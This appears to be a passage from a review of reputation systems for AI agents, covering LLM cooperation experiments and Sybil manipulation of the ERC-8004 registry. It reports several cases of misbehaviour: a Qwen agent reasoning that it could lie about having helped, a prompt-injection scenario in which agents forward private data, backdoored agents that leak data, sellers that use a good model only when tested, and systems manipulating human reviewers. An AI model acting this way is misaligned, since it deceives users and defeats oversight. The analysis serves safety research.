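Zhu and colleagues class the first four models in the table as chat models and the last four as reasoning models. An earlier study by Piedrahita and colleagues suggested that stronger reasoning makes models less cooperative. Zhu and colleagues think instead that stronger reasoning makes them more sensitive to incentives. Their reasoning models never helped without messages and almost never helped when they knew which round was last, as theory predicts for self-interested agents. GPT-4o mini helped 96 per cent of the time even when it knew which round was last.

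They also varied the discount factor, which the prompt stated. With these payoffs, helping is worthwhile only if the factor is at least 0.2. At 0.1, DeepSeek with thinking on never helped, and at 0.5 it helped 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini always helped at both settings.

The models do not divide neatly into chat and reasoning groups. DeepSeek with thinking off, a chat model, also refused to help whenever it knew which round was last, and Kimi, classed as a reasoning model, helped about half the time at a discount factor of 0.1. DeepSeek with thinking on and off provides the cleanest comparison because the underlying model is the same. In a second game, in which both partners chose simultaneously whether to help, thinking raised cooperation from 68 to 100 per cent.

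A model that helps regardless of incentives is a good partner where no reputation system exists, but it is also easy to exploit. It also may not help in every setting. Zhu and colleagues ran a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers chose between high and low quality, and buyers chose between standard goods and more expensive customised ones, which were the better buy only if the quality was high. GPT-4o mini, which had been generous in the donation game, never supplied high quality without public reviews and did so only 13 per cent of the time with them.

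Reviews changed the market most for DeepSeek with thinking on. Its sellers supplied high quality 99 per cent of the time with reviews and 11 per cent without them, and its buyers chose customised goods 95 per cent of the time instead of 8. With o4-mini, reviews mainly affected the buyers. Sellers supplied high quality about 82 per cent of the time with or without reviews, but buyers chose customised goods 72 per cent of the time with reviews and 27 per cent without them.

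The results were weaker in an investment game. An investor sent money to a partner, the amount was tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. Public messages raised the share invested by DeepSeek with thinking on from nothing to 70 per cent, but Kimi invested nothing with or without them.

### Defectors and false witnesses

When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never wrote messages, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. The researchers then added two colluders that never helped, praised each other and accused honest agents of refusing. With most models, the ordinary agents compared the reports with their own experience and discounted the false ones, so they earned more than the colluders.

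The honest agents earned more than the colluders, but they may still have earned less than they would have without the attack. The test also had only two colluders, who could neither change their names nor add new ones, so it provides little evidence about a Sybil attack, in which false witnesses might outnumber real ones.

Some false reports came from ordinary agents. A Gemini agent publicly thanked a donor for cooperating after the donor had refused to help it, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor that had just helped it. Cooperation persisted to varying degrees despite these errors.

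The system was less robust when donors could also publish their own account of what they had done. Llama's cooperation rate fell from 94 to 15 per cent, Kimi's from 73 to 22 and Qwen's from 69 to zero. Only 36 per cent of Qwen's accounts were true. One Qwen donor reasoned that in the first round it could refuse to help and claim that it had helped, because there was no history to contradict it. The recipient's report would contradict the claim, but the donor expected others to be unsure which account to believe. DeepSeek with thinking on and o4-mini helped at least 94 per cent of the time and almost always reported truthfully. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the system still promotes cooperation in most models. However, if a market lets sellers answer their critics, some of the answers will probably be lies.

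### What words add to a score

To test whether the language matters, Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation usually collapsed when the agents weren't told what the digits meant. For example, o4-mini helped 20 per cent of the time instead of 98 per cent. One o4-mini donor reasoned that a signal without an agreed meaning could not earn it any future help.

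When the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, four of the eight models cooperated as much as they had with full messages. The other four cooperated less, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals cannot fully replace language. The first comparison supports this conclusion better than the second. Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 60 to 47 per cent when the digits were explained in the prompt, but each figure has a standard error of at least 20 percentage points. Qwen's larger drop, from 69 to 36 per cent, is also uncertain.

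The clearest advantage of language is therefore that agents can use it without first agreeing on a code. This matters in an open system, where agents come from different makers. If they share a code, a simple score may work nearly as well as language in a game where the only thing to report is whether somebody helped. An agent reporting a garbled manual would have more to explain, but this experiment did not test reports that complicated.

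### When agents can choose their partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests a system closer to ordinary gossip. In RepuNet, each agent keeps a written opinion of every agent it knows about and a score from −1 to 1. After an encounter, an agent updates its opinion of its partner, decides whether to stay connected, and may tell a third agent what happened. The listener rates the story's credibility, taking into account the speaker's reputation and how reliable earlier gossip has been.

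The 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini in the main experiments. Their prompts described ten of them as self-interested and ten as altruistic or community-minded. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments that depended on a partner keeping its word. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
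|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Altruistic prompts alone did not sustain cooperation, which fell to 9 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma even though half the agents had such prompts. The prompts may still have helped reputation get started, because agents can find good partners more easily when half the population starts out ready to cooperate. Zhu and colleagues avoided this complication by making every agent self-interested.

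Gossip itself added only two to four points in RepuNet. It had a large effect in ALIGN, but RepuNet's agents could meet the same partners repeatedly and drop the bad ones, so they had less need of other agents' opinions. In the prisoner's dilemma, networks that began without any links developed clusters of cooperators, with the defectors left at the edges. Agents can exclude defectors this way without a shared record, but each agent has to go through a few bad encounters before it knows whom to avoid.

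### Do language models praise too much?

Reid and colleagues warn that when language models pass on and combine reports, they systematically give praise too much weight. They recommend that reputation platforms reward negative reports. Their source is the RepuNet study, which found that about 90 per cent of gossip in the energy-saving game was positive and that the agents others talked about most had the best reputations.

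The evidence does not fully support this warning. About 85 per cent of the agents were taking part in the programme by the end of that game, so the mostly positive gossip may have been accurate. Ren and colleagues measured the tone of the messages with a program trained on tweets. They did not compare each message with what the agent it described had done, or test whether listeners gave praise more weight than criticism.

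A better test would look at what agents write after bad conduct, and ALIGN offers some evidence on this. In the donation game, reasoning models mostly criticised donors that refused to help, while chat models mostly wrote neutral comments. In the game where both partners chose at once, about 43 per cent of reasoning models' messages about a refusal were negative, compared with about 38 per cent of chat models' messages. Some neutral messages may have been fair, since an agent that refuses a known defector deserves no criticism. But a neutral comment about a real offence would leave the next buyer uninformed, as the polite ratings on eBay did.

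Rewarding negative reports could correct this but could also encourage false complaints. A platform would do better to first measure how often its agents fail to report bad conduct that the platform can verify.

### Agents that learn without language

Experiments with other kinds of learning agent can show what reputation does without habits learned from human text. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that bring reward. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents split into random groups of five. They learned to defect without reputation, but cooperated about 95 per cent of the time with it, whether they shared their opinions with a few others or with everyone.

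However, Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, a number from −1 to 1, directly to its reward, so the agents did not have to discover that a good reputation is useful. Defecting gained an agent 1 per round, while the difference between the worst and best reputations was worth 2. A real seller gets no such bonus and benefits from a good reputation only if buyers act on it.

Sharing opinions made more difference in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples and can temporarily remove one another from play. Apples stop growing back in an area that the agents pick bare. Agents trained with reputation had an average harvest more than twice that of agents trained without it. Sharing opinions with the whole population gave the largest harvest but also the least equal one. Wu and Silva suggest that agents with bad reputations became targets for everybody and had little chance to recover.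 Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gains without this inequality. All the agents reported truthfully, so it is unclear how well either arrangement would work if agents lied.

It is less clear whether a whole population can learn reputation-based cooperation from scratch. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues, in which learning agents began to cooperate only if some agents followed fixed strategies or the learners received an extra reward. Lin and colleagues removed the extra reward, but only one of their agents was a learner, and the rest followed fixed strategies.

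Their learner earned 99 per cent of the full-cooperation payoff when the same agents met repeatedly, but only 79 per cent when each pair could meet just once in a given role. In the second case it still treated good and bad partners differently, but it gave every donor the same report, so its reports couldn't help anyone choose a partner. An agent can therefore learn to protect its own reputation without learning to report usefully on others.

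The learner also used its reports for its own benefit. One fixed partner became more generous when its own reputation was high, so the learner gained by praising it. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the learner exploited partners in good standing when this brought more reward than cooperating. It was learning the response to its partners' rules that brought the most reward, and that response only sometimes included honesty.

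### From nine agents to an open market

The largest of these populations, in one of Lin and colleagues' tests, had 30 agents. The language-model experiments in ALIGN and RepuNet used at most 20. ALIGN puts the entire message log into each agent's prompt, which would not work in a large market. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. That would save space, but the agent might then miss evidence that the witnesses are unreliable.

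The games also make misconduct easy to recognise, because a recipient in ALIGN always knows whether the donor helped. But the pump firm cannot tell a good Finnish translation from a bad one, so it cannot usefully report on quality, even in plain language.

The prompts also affected the results. They stated the payoffs, the discount factor and the agent's goal, and in the main ALIGN runs they included an explanation of how to check whether a single departure from a strategy would raise the agent's payoff. Without that explanation, cooperation in the donation game fell from 94 to 58 per cent for Llama and rose from 60 to 91 per cent for Gemini. Without the step in which agents reflect on earlier rounds, Kimi and Qwen stopped helping altogether. With thinking on, DeepSeek cooperated fully in every version. The results for the weaker models therefore depend heavily on the set-up. A deployed agent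 would have to work out for itself how much future business is at stake, and its principal may have given it several conflicting goals.

Each ALIGN population in the table also ran on a single model, so the agents probably meant similar things by praise and criticism. In an open market, a GPT-4o mini buyer might comment neutrally on conduct that an o4-mini buyer would condemn. A third agent would have to know this to compare a seller reviewed by one with a seller reviewed by the other.

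The language models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and people now use much more capable ones. Ren and colleagues repeated only their prisoner's dilemma on other models, Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got 95 per cent cooperation with each. If newer models follow incentives as closely as the strongest ones in ALIGN did, they should behave well where buyers can recognise and report bad work. They may also be quicker to notice when buyers can't judge the work, as at the pump firm, where nobody reads Finnish.

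## How have public reputation registries for AI agents worked so far?

Since January 2026, anybody has been able to register an AI agent on the Ethereum blockchain and rate other people's agents there, using a standard called ERC-8004. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote it to let agents from different organisations find and judge one another without a company in the middle.

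### The three registries

ERC-8004 consists of three registries, each a program on the blockchain:

- **Identity.** Each agent gets a number and a digital token, and whoever holds the token owns the agent. The token points to a registration file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it.
- **Reputation.** Any account can rate any agent, except the accounts of the agent's owner and authorised operators. A rating is a number, with up to two tags for what it measures, such as "uptime". It can link to a file with details, including proof of payment.
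- **Validation.** This registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator might redo the job and lose a deposit if it reports falsely.

The third registry is not in official use yet. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, reports that the developers withdrew it for rework, while the other two run on more than twenty networks. (Singh writes for Alchemy, which sells access to these networks.)

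The pump firm's agent could use the identity registry to find translators and the reputation registry to read their ratings. After paying a translator through a service such as x402, it could post its own rating. But the standard has no official score for a translator, so the agent has to supply a list of reviewers, and the registry returns the average of their ratings. The designers left it to others to decide which reviewers to believe and to build better scores.

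Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* were stricter about who could rate. In the first (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the seller had to authorise a customer's rating when it accepted the job. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but stated that Sybil attacks were still possible. One contributor to the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, asked the designers to drop the authorisation, arguing that it discouraged feedback without stopping Sybils. The version that went live requires no authorisation and has practically no limit on scores.

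The objection was right about false praise, since a seller could authorise its own fake customers. But the rule made bad-mouthing harder, because a competitor could not complain about a seller that had never accepted a job from it.

The identity tokens also create a new way to cheat, because owners can sell them and an agent's ratings go with its token. A cheat can therefore buy a good reputation as well as discard a bad one, as whitewashers do. The blockchain records the sale, so a careful customer can check whether the current owner earned the ratings.

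### What the registries contain

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
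| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the registered agents had a valid file that declared a service. The number of working agents was probably lower, because the count included agents whether or not their services responded. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had no registration file. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain.

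Some of these empty registrations are harmless. Platforms register identities in bulk for their users, and an account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to other accounts. But the number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many a buyer could hire.

OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, followed the Ethereum blockchain until 9 June 2026 and found that about 95 per cent of agents were inactive and that agents rarely rated one another. Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, but agents can use such accounts too, so some of the reviewers may have been agents. A reader of the study pointed out that agents may also deal with and judge one another without recording it on the blockchain.

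### Ratings without a dealing

Xiong and colleagues checked whether each rating's file contained a proof of payment or a reference to a specific task. On every blockchain they studied, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings had neither.

A missing receipt does not prove that a reviewer never dealt with the agent, so the researchers also looked at the reviewers' payments. Only 6.2 per cent of the reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. The rest may have used a free service or paid in some other way. Still, 41 per cent of the rated agents on Base had no registration file, so a customer could not have learned from the registry how to reach them.

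The ratings also measure different things. Reviewers use the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. If an agent has a review of 4 out of 5, an uptime of 99 per cent and revenue of $1,500, its average rating is 534. Averaging only the ratings with a single tag does not always solve this, because some reviewers use the tag "review" for marks out of 5 and others use it for marks out of 100.

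If the scores measured an agent's quality, agents that score well on one blockchain should tend to score well on another. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found almost no correlation between their scores on the two (0.05). Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

### Tracing reviewers to a common source of money

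Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers with a common owner by tracing who first funded each account. A new blockchain account needs money to pay transaction fees, and the public ledger shows who sent it first. If account A was the first to fund B, and B was the first to fund C, they put B and C in A's group. They also linked groups across blockchains when the same address appeared on more than one, and flagged reviewers who shared a source of funds.

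This method can flag honest reviewers. Many people get their first funds from the same exchange, and the rule, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, excludes funders that are programs on the blockchain but does not exclude exchanges. A platform that pays its users' fees would also make unrelated customers look like one group. Following the money through several accounts makes such mistakes worse, because one shared funder at the top can connect everyone below it.

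The method can also miss Sybils if an attacker funds each account from a different source or through a program. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one then became inactive. The shared-funder rule alone would not link these accounts, but Xiong and colleagues found them by tracing the program's transactions back to the operator.

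Patterns in the ratings support some of the flags. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers funded by a single source wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on the chain. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. Twenty independent customers seem unlikely to have produced this pattern.

Some of the reviewers may not have been trying to deceive anyone, though. Many tags on Base concern risk, such as "contractrisk", and a company using several accounts to check every agent automatically would produce a similar pattern. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings lowered the typical agent's score by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, they raised it by 11 points, which looks more like promotion.

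The ratings with proof of payment are harder to interpret. On Base, 669 ratings cited a payment that Xiong and colleagues could find on the blockchain, and all but one of the payments went through the same marketplace. By their counts, at least 612 of these ratings came from flagged reviewers. Perhaps sellers paid themselves or reviewers copied other people's receipts, but the flag may also have caught real customers whose accounts shared a funder.

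The exact share of Sybils is therefore uncertain, especially on Base. But even if every Sybil flag were wrong, a buyer would have almost no evidence that the reviewers had used the agents they rated.

### What it costs to move an average

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to move the average to a target τ. The existing ratings add up to nm, so a single new rating x has to satisfy (nm + x) ÷ (n + 1) = τ. This gives

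x = (n + 1)τ − nm

If a translator has ten ratings that average 80 and buyers require an average of 90, an attacker can reach it by adding one rating of 190 (11 × 90 − 10 × 80), which the live registry accepts. An attacker can lower a score in the same way. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

A cap on scores rules out these extreme values, but the attacker can post several ratings at the maximum v instead. The number needed, rounded up, is

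k = n(τ − m) ÷ (v − τ)

If the maximum rating is 100, the translator in the example needs 10 × 10 ÷ 10 = 10 extra ratings. Most real agents need fewer because they have few ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that, among ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale, the median agent could reach 90 with one additional rating of 100.

The median cost of posting a rating was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. The ten ratings in the capped example would therefore cost less than three cents on Base. The attacker could post all ten from one account, because an account can rate an agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

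Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a rating with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute with certainty, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was $16.74. These totals leave out payments through shared accounts and marketplaces, so some agents earned more.

However, an attacker would gain only the extra orders from buyers who believe the false ratings, not the agent's past revenue. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether buyers acted on the ratings or lost money because of them. Still, at a quarter of a cent per rating, a single order could pay for the attack.

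### Were the averages ever meant to be trusted?

The designers reply that nobody should use the raw average of all ratings to decide whom to trust. According to the specification, such averages are open to Sybil attacks, so the registry's own summary requires a list of reviewers. Buyers can also filter by tag, and the designers expect other services to compute better scores. Singh likewise argues that the standard is meant to put trust signals in a shared public format, and that its designers never promised ratings nobody could fake.

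If the pump firm's agent counts only reviewers it trusts, it is well protected against the rating of 190, because a stranger's rating has no effect, whatever its value. But a new buyer doesn't know which reviewers to trust, so somebody has to choose them, as with EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers.

Xiong and colleagues add that the services that were supposed to judge the reviewers do not exist yet. Some companies compute their own scores for agents. One such company, Helixa, ignores the registry's average, but this helps only the buyers who use Helixa. Services that build their scores from the registry's ratings also need enough honest ratings. On Base, removing the flagged reviewers leaves most rated agents with no ratings.

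Developers in the *ERC-8004* thread have discussed a simpler filter that would mark a score as unreliable unless the agent has more than ten different reviewers and more than 0.3 reviewers per rating. This would catch the reviewer with 1,181 ratings, but not an operator with 80 accounts that each rate the same agent once, because that agent would have 80 different reviewers and the maximum ratio of 1.

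### Six proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

1. Define a standard test for whether an agent is working, and hide the others from searches.
2. Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and create one standard tag for an overall rating.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme ratings, and limit each reviewer's influence.
4. Require evidence of a payment or task, or at least show how many ratings have it.
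5. Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example with a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute shows the rating was false.
6. Group reviewers by source of funds or verified identity, limit each group's influence, and stop owners from rating their agents through accounts they have funded.

The first two would make the registry easier to use while adding little burden for honest agents. The third would stop a single huge number from deciding a score, but when there are few ratings, one more can still move the median a lot. If five customers rate a translator 70 and five rate it 90, the median is 80, and one additional rating of 100 raises it to 90.

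Requiring evidence is more promising, provided that the registry checks each payment. But a receipt does not prove that the customer was independent, because a seller can pay itself from another account. Anduin was designed to resist this attack.

Deposits would raise the cost further. A contributor to the standard's discussion thread proposed requiring them from sellers instead of reviewers, with larger deposits for more valuable jobs and independent validators to settle complaints. Either version would be hard on honest participants who have little money. The sixth change most directly addresses the problem of one party using many names, but it would also repeat the funding method's errors, so unrelated customers of one exchange might have to share a single vote.

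Better evidence can also expose customers. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) points out that ERC-8004 creates a permanent public record of who deals with whom. If the pump firm rates its translator, competitors may be able to work out which markets it is about to enter, so it has a reason not to post a rating. ACTA would let agents prove facts about themselves, such as having a real person behind them, without revealing whom they deal with. Like Friedman and Resnick's lifetime names, these credentials need an issuer that others trust.

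The designers could still adopt such changes. In September 2026, ERC-8004 was still a draft, and Singh warned developers that its interfaces might change again.

### Counting owners and checking credentials

Public counts of agents can mislead outside blockchains too. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon had more than 1.5 million registered agents. When the security company Wiz found the site's database exposed, it counted about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. People may have good reasons to run several agents, so this ratio is not necessarily a sign of an attack. But if each agent had one vote on a seller's reputation, the average owner would have 88 votes.

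Project NANDA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building another way for agents to find one another. Its index points to a signed description of each agent, and third parties can add credentials to vouch for particular claims. For example, a translators' association could certify that an agent had passed a test in technical Finnish. This certificate would help the pump firm more than a hundred ratings from customers who, like the firm, cannot read Finnish. The firm would still have to decide whether to trust the association, and the certificate might become inaccurate if the seller changed its translation software after the test.

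## What can reputation contribute to governing AI agents?

Public registries such as ERC-8004 admit anyone and leave buyers to decide whom to trust. Other designers want to screen participants before admitting them and use reputation among those admitted.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and their Google DeepMind colleagues propose a market of this kind. They worry that human-level general ability could emerge from many limited agents working together, without any one developer having built it. Agents would trade in a controlled environment connected to the outside world only through monitored channels. To enter, each agent would need a cryptographic identity in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified legal identity. If an agent breached trust, the market could revoke its credentials, freeze its deposit and flag its past transactions for investigation. Reputation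 is one of the market's ten features, and the market is one of four layers of defence, alongside safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and regulation.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, had already suggested building reputations out of signed certificates. A marketplace could certify that a seller had completed an order, and a later buyer that trusted the marketplace could check the signature. They also raised the possibility of making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

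*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that gives regulators an even larger role. Agents send signed records of their actions to a regulator or group of regulators, who compute reputations and settle disputes. A ledger with restricted membership stores a short cryptographic summary of each batch of 128 records, so that any later change to the records can be detected.

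*The Agent Economy* (2026) takes the opposite position. An agent creates its own identity when it starts up and can trade at once, without a human sponsor. Others decide how far to trust it from its public record, which can include permanent evidence of misconduct. This approach is attractive because nobody has the power to shut out a newcomer or a rival.

In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe a middle course called polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate side by side and agents choose which standards to adopt. Until such authorities are reliable, they advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. They say a reputation system must resist Sybil attacks and correct the tendency of language models to give praise too much weight, and they found no deployed system that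 does either. The evidence for the second requirement is thin, as an earlier section explained, but vulnerability to Sybil attacks is a serious problem on its own.

### Whose reputation is it?

All these proposals need something to attach a record to. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the trained model, which stays the same until somebody retrains it, from the configured agent, whose instructions and tools may last for only one task. It treats the authority that a principal grants to an agent as a separate matter again. A bad report about a translation could therefore go on several records:

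| Record kept for | What it is good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's name | Easy to look up | The owner can sell it, drop it or change what runs behind it |
| The configured agent | Closest guide to the next order | May be too short-lived to build up a record |
| The model | Finds faults that many agents share | Mixes careful operators with careless ones |
| The principal | Gives somebody a reason to prevent the next failure | Poor guide to a new product |

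Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that ERC-8004 provides only a "protocol identity", a lasting registry entry, and not an "economic identity", meaning somebody who suffers the consequences of misconduct. A score attached to a registry entry can still help a buyer predict how the next delivery will go, but it deters cheating only if a bad score hurts the agent's principal.

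Even an agent's name is ambiguous. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that Internet standards have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. If a translation agent creates a subagent to handle the diagrams, a buyer may not know which of them it is rating. The simplest solution is to record the rating against the principal that took the order and let that principal work out which part failed.

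### A model swapped overnight

Suppose a seller has delivered 190 good translations and 10 bad ones, for a beta score of 0.95. Its operator then replaces the model with a cheaper one that gets only half the orders right. The score takes 98 more orders to fall to 0.80, and about 49 of those customers get a bad translation.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) treats the model as a replaceable part of an agent whose identity lasts when the model changes. This makes sense for a personal assistant, which should keep its owner's commitments after an upgrade. But someone who buys translations from an agent is mostly paying for the model's work.

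One remedy is to keep the seller's name but start a new count for each model version, carrying over only part of the old record. If the buyer counts the old outcomes at a tenth of their weight, the seller's score restarts at 0.91 and falls to 0.80 after eight orders instead of 98. An honest seller that installs a better model loses only 0.04 at first.

But the buyer has to know about the swap, and a dishonest seller will not disclose it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an agent that registers, earns a high reputation and then secretly changes its model. A certificate that names the model may not help, because an attacker who compromises the issuer can have the new model certified too. The proposed defence combines a fingerprint of the code with a fingerprint of the agent's behaviour. A checker compares the behavioural fingerprint with how the agent acts while running. A further layer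 records who owns the agent and is liable for it.

A behavioural fingerprint could catch a crude model swap, but it could also raise false alarms after ordinary updates. A seller might evade it by using the good model for anything that looked like a test and the cheap one for everything else. Sometimes the company that supplies the model updates it without the seller knowing. It still seems right to record the resulting failures against the seller, because the seller can test the supplier's model or switch suppliers, and the buyer can't.

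### A thousand agents with one model

Suppose a thousand sellers use the same model, and each has 100 good deliveries and no bad ones. A new type of safety warning appears in Portuguese manuals, and all the sellers garble it on the same day. Each seller's score drops from 0.99 to 0.98. The market has produced a thousand dangerous manuals, but no seller's record looks alarming.

Using several sellers doesn't protect the buyer if a shared model makes them all fail together. If three sellers each fail on one order in a hundred, independently of one another, all three will fail on the same order about once in a million. If they fail together, that happens about once in a hundred. Reviewers that run on the same model as the seller may also overlook the seller's mistakes.

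A pooled record for each model would immediately reveal a fault shared by the agents that use it, and the bad reports would also reach the developer, who can fix the fault. But the pool depends on sellers disclosing which model they use. Reid and colleagues warn that in an open environment nobody can verify how many agents rely on the same model, and that disclosure is neither compulsory nor easy to check.

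### Four kinds of harm

For reputation to discipline an agent, somebody has to notice the harm and report it. The record has to follow whoever could have prevented it, and that party has to expect to lose more future business than it gains. These conditions hold to very different degrees for different harms:

| Harm | Does a customer notice and report it? | Does the record warn the next customer? | Does the threat of lost business deter it? |
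|---|---|---|---|
| Poor service | Often, though not at the pump firm | Yes, if the seller stays the same | Yes, if orders are small and trade is regular |
| An agent hijacked by malicious text | Sometimes, after the damage | Poorly | Not the attacker, though it may make owners more careful |
| Damage to outsiders | Rarely, and the customer may be pleased | Only if outsiders can report | No, and the harmful conduct may win orders |
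| A single catastrophic act | Yes, but too late | No | No |

**Poor service** is what reputation systems were built for, and most of the evidence for them concerns it.

In a **hijacking**, the agent whose record is affected is not the party at fault. Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker compromises a popular server that offers agents tools such as translation. The tools still return what agents expect, but they add hidden instructions to forward private data. Some agents obey, while others pass the text on in a summary, and within hours the instructions are running at dozens of organisations. The server's good reputation makes the attack worse because it is why so many agents use the server.

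Hijacking can also start before an agent has any record. Reid and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and colleagues, who planted backdoors in agents by poisoning a small part of their training data. The backdoors survived later training and made the agents leak confidential information more than 80 per cent of the time. Such an agent could work normally and collect good reports until somebody triggered the backdoor.

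Technical barriers are more useful here. *Distributional AGI Safety* mentions CaMeL, a system that controls where an agent's data may go. An agent that falls for a malicious instruction still cannot send the data anywhere the rules forbid. Reputation can add a little pressure on operators to be careful. If careless operators suffer more hijackings, their records will eventually show it, and buyers can avoid them.

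**Damage to outsiders** may not appear in the ratings. Suppose a seller saves 2 on each manual by skipping a safety check, which exposes the pump's operators to an expected harm of 5. The buyer gets its manual sooner and leaves a good report. As with unfair norms, the reputation system works as designed but rewards the wrong conduct. The market could let the operators file reports, but they probably don't know which agent translated the manual, and people who weren't harmed could falsely claim that they were.

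Economists' usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm. Tomašev and colleagues apply it to agents that fill a shared database with repetitive text, making searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. The database would charge a lot to add a text that is 95 per cent redundant with existing entries, and very little to add a new, verifiable one. Likewise, a charge of 5 for skipping the safety check would make the check worthwhile for the translator. But somebody would have to estimate the harm and find out who had skipped the check, which is much harder than measuring how similar two texts are.

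**A catastrophic act** does its damage before anyone can learn from a bad report. Under the beta model, an agent that has completed 1,000 jobs without a failure still has a 1 in 1,002 chance of failing on the next. That risk is acceptable for lunch menus but too high for running a power grid. The model also assumes a constant failure rate, but an agent might behave well until it found an opportunity worth sacrificing its reputation for. Several agents could also cause a disaster together while each did a part that looked harmless and kept a spotless record.

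Here the controls have to work before an agent acts. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes limiting what each agent can access, having people approve consequential actions, and watching the network for clusters of agents that are becoming unusually capable together. The paper concedes that human approval might fail too, because a highly capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

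Large-scale theft falls between everyday poor service and catastrophe in severity. Gatta and colleagues modelled a seller whose good reputation brings in more business, and therefore more money to steal.

Suppose a seller handles $1,000 of its customers' money in each period, keeps 3 per cent as a fee, and has a discount factor of 0.95. Its honest business is worth $30 ÷ 0.05, or $600. It could steal the $1,000, but starting again under a new name would cost $1,000, so it stays honest. Once its reputation has grown and it handles $10,000 per period, its honest business is worth $6,000. Stealing the $10,000 would leave it with $9,000 after paying the same $1,000 to restart, even without counting what it earns under its new name.

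When reputations change slowly, the temptation grows with reputation if

θ(1 − δ) > f

where θ is the share of the money that the seller can steal, δ is the discount factor and f is the fee. In the example, 0.05 is greater than 0.03. With a fee of 10 per cent, the same growth in reputation would make the seller more reliable, because its honest business would be worth $20,000. A high score is therefore most dangerous in markets where agents handle a lot of other people's money for a small fee.

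A forfeitable deposit can keep the larger seller honest. If the seller has to deposit 60 per cent of the money it handles, it loses $6,000 by stealing, which leaves a gain of $3,000. If tying up the deposit costs 1 per cent per period, its honest business is still worth $4,800, more than it would gain by stealing. But that cost takes a fifth of its income. Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit can backfire if tying up the money costs more than 1 − δ per period, or 5 per cent here, because holding the deposit forever would then cost the seller more than losing it once.

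A deposit proportional to the money handled is easier on newcomers than a flat fee, but someone has to decide when the seller forfeits it. Tomašev and colleagues would have an independent AI overseer decide, though the overseer would need protection against manipulation. *The Agent Economy* would let agents pledge their reputations as collateral instead of money. This helps agents that have no money, but the loss of an agent's reputation would not repay a victim who lost $10,000.

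### Binding agents to principals

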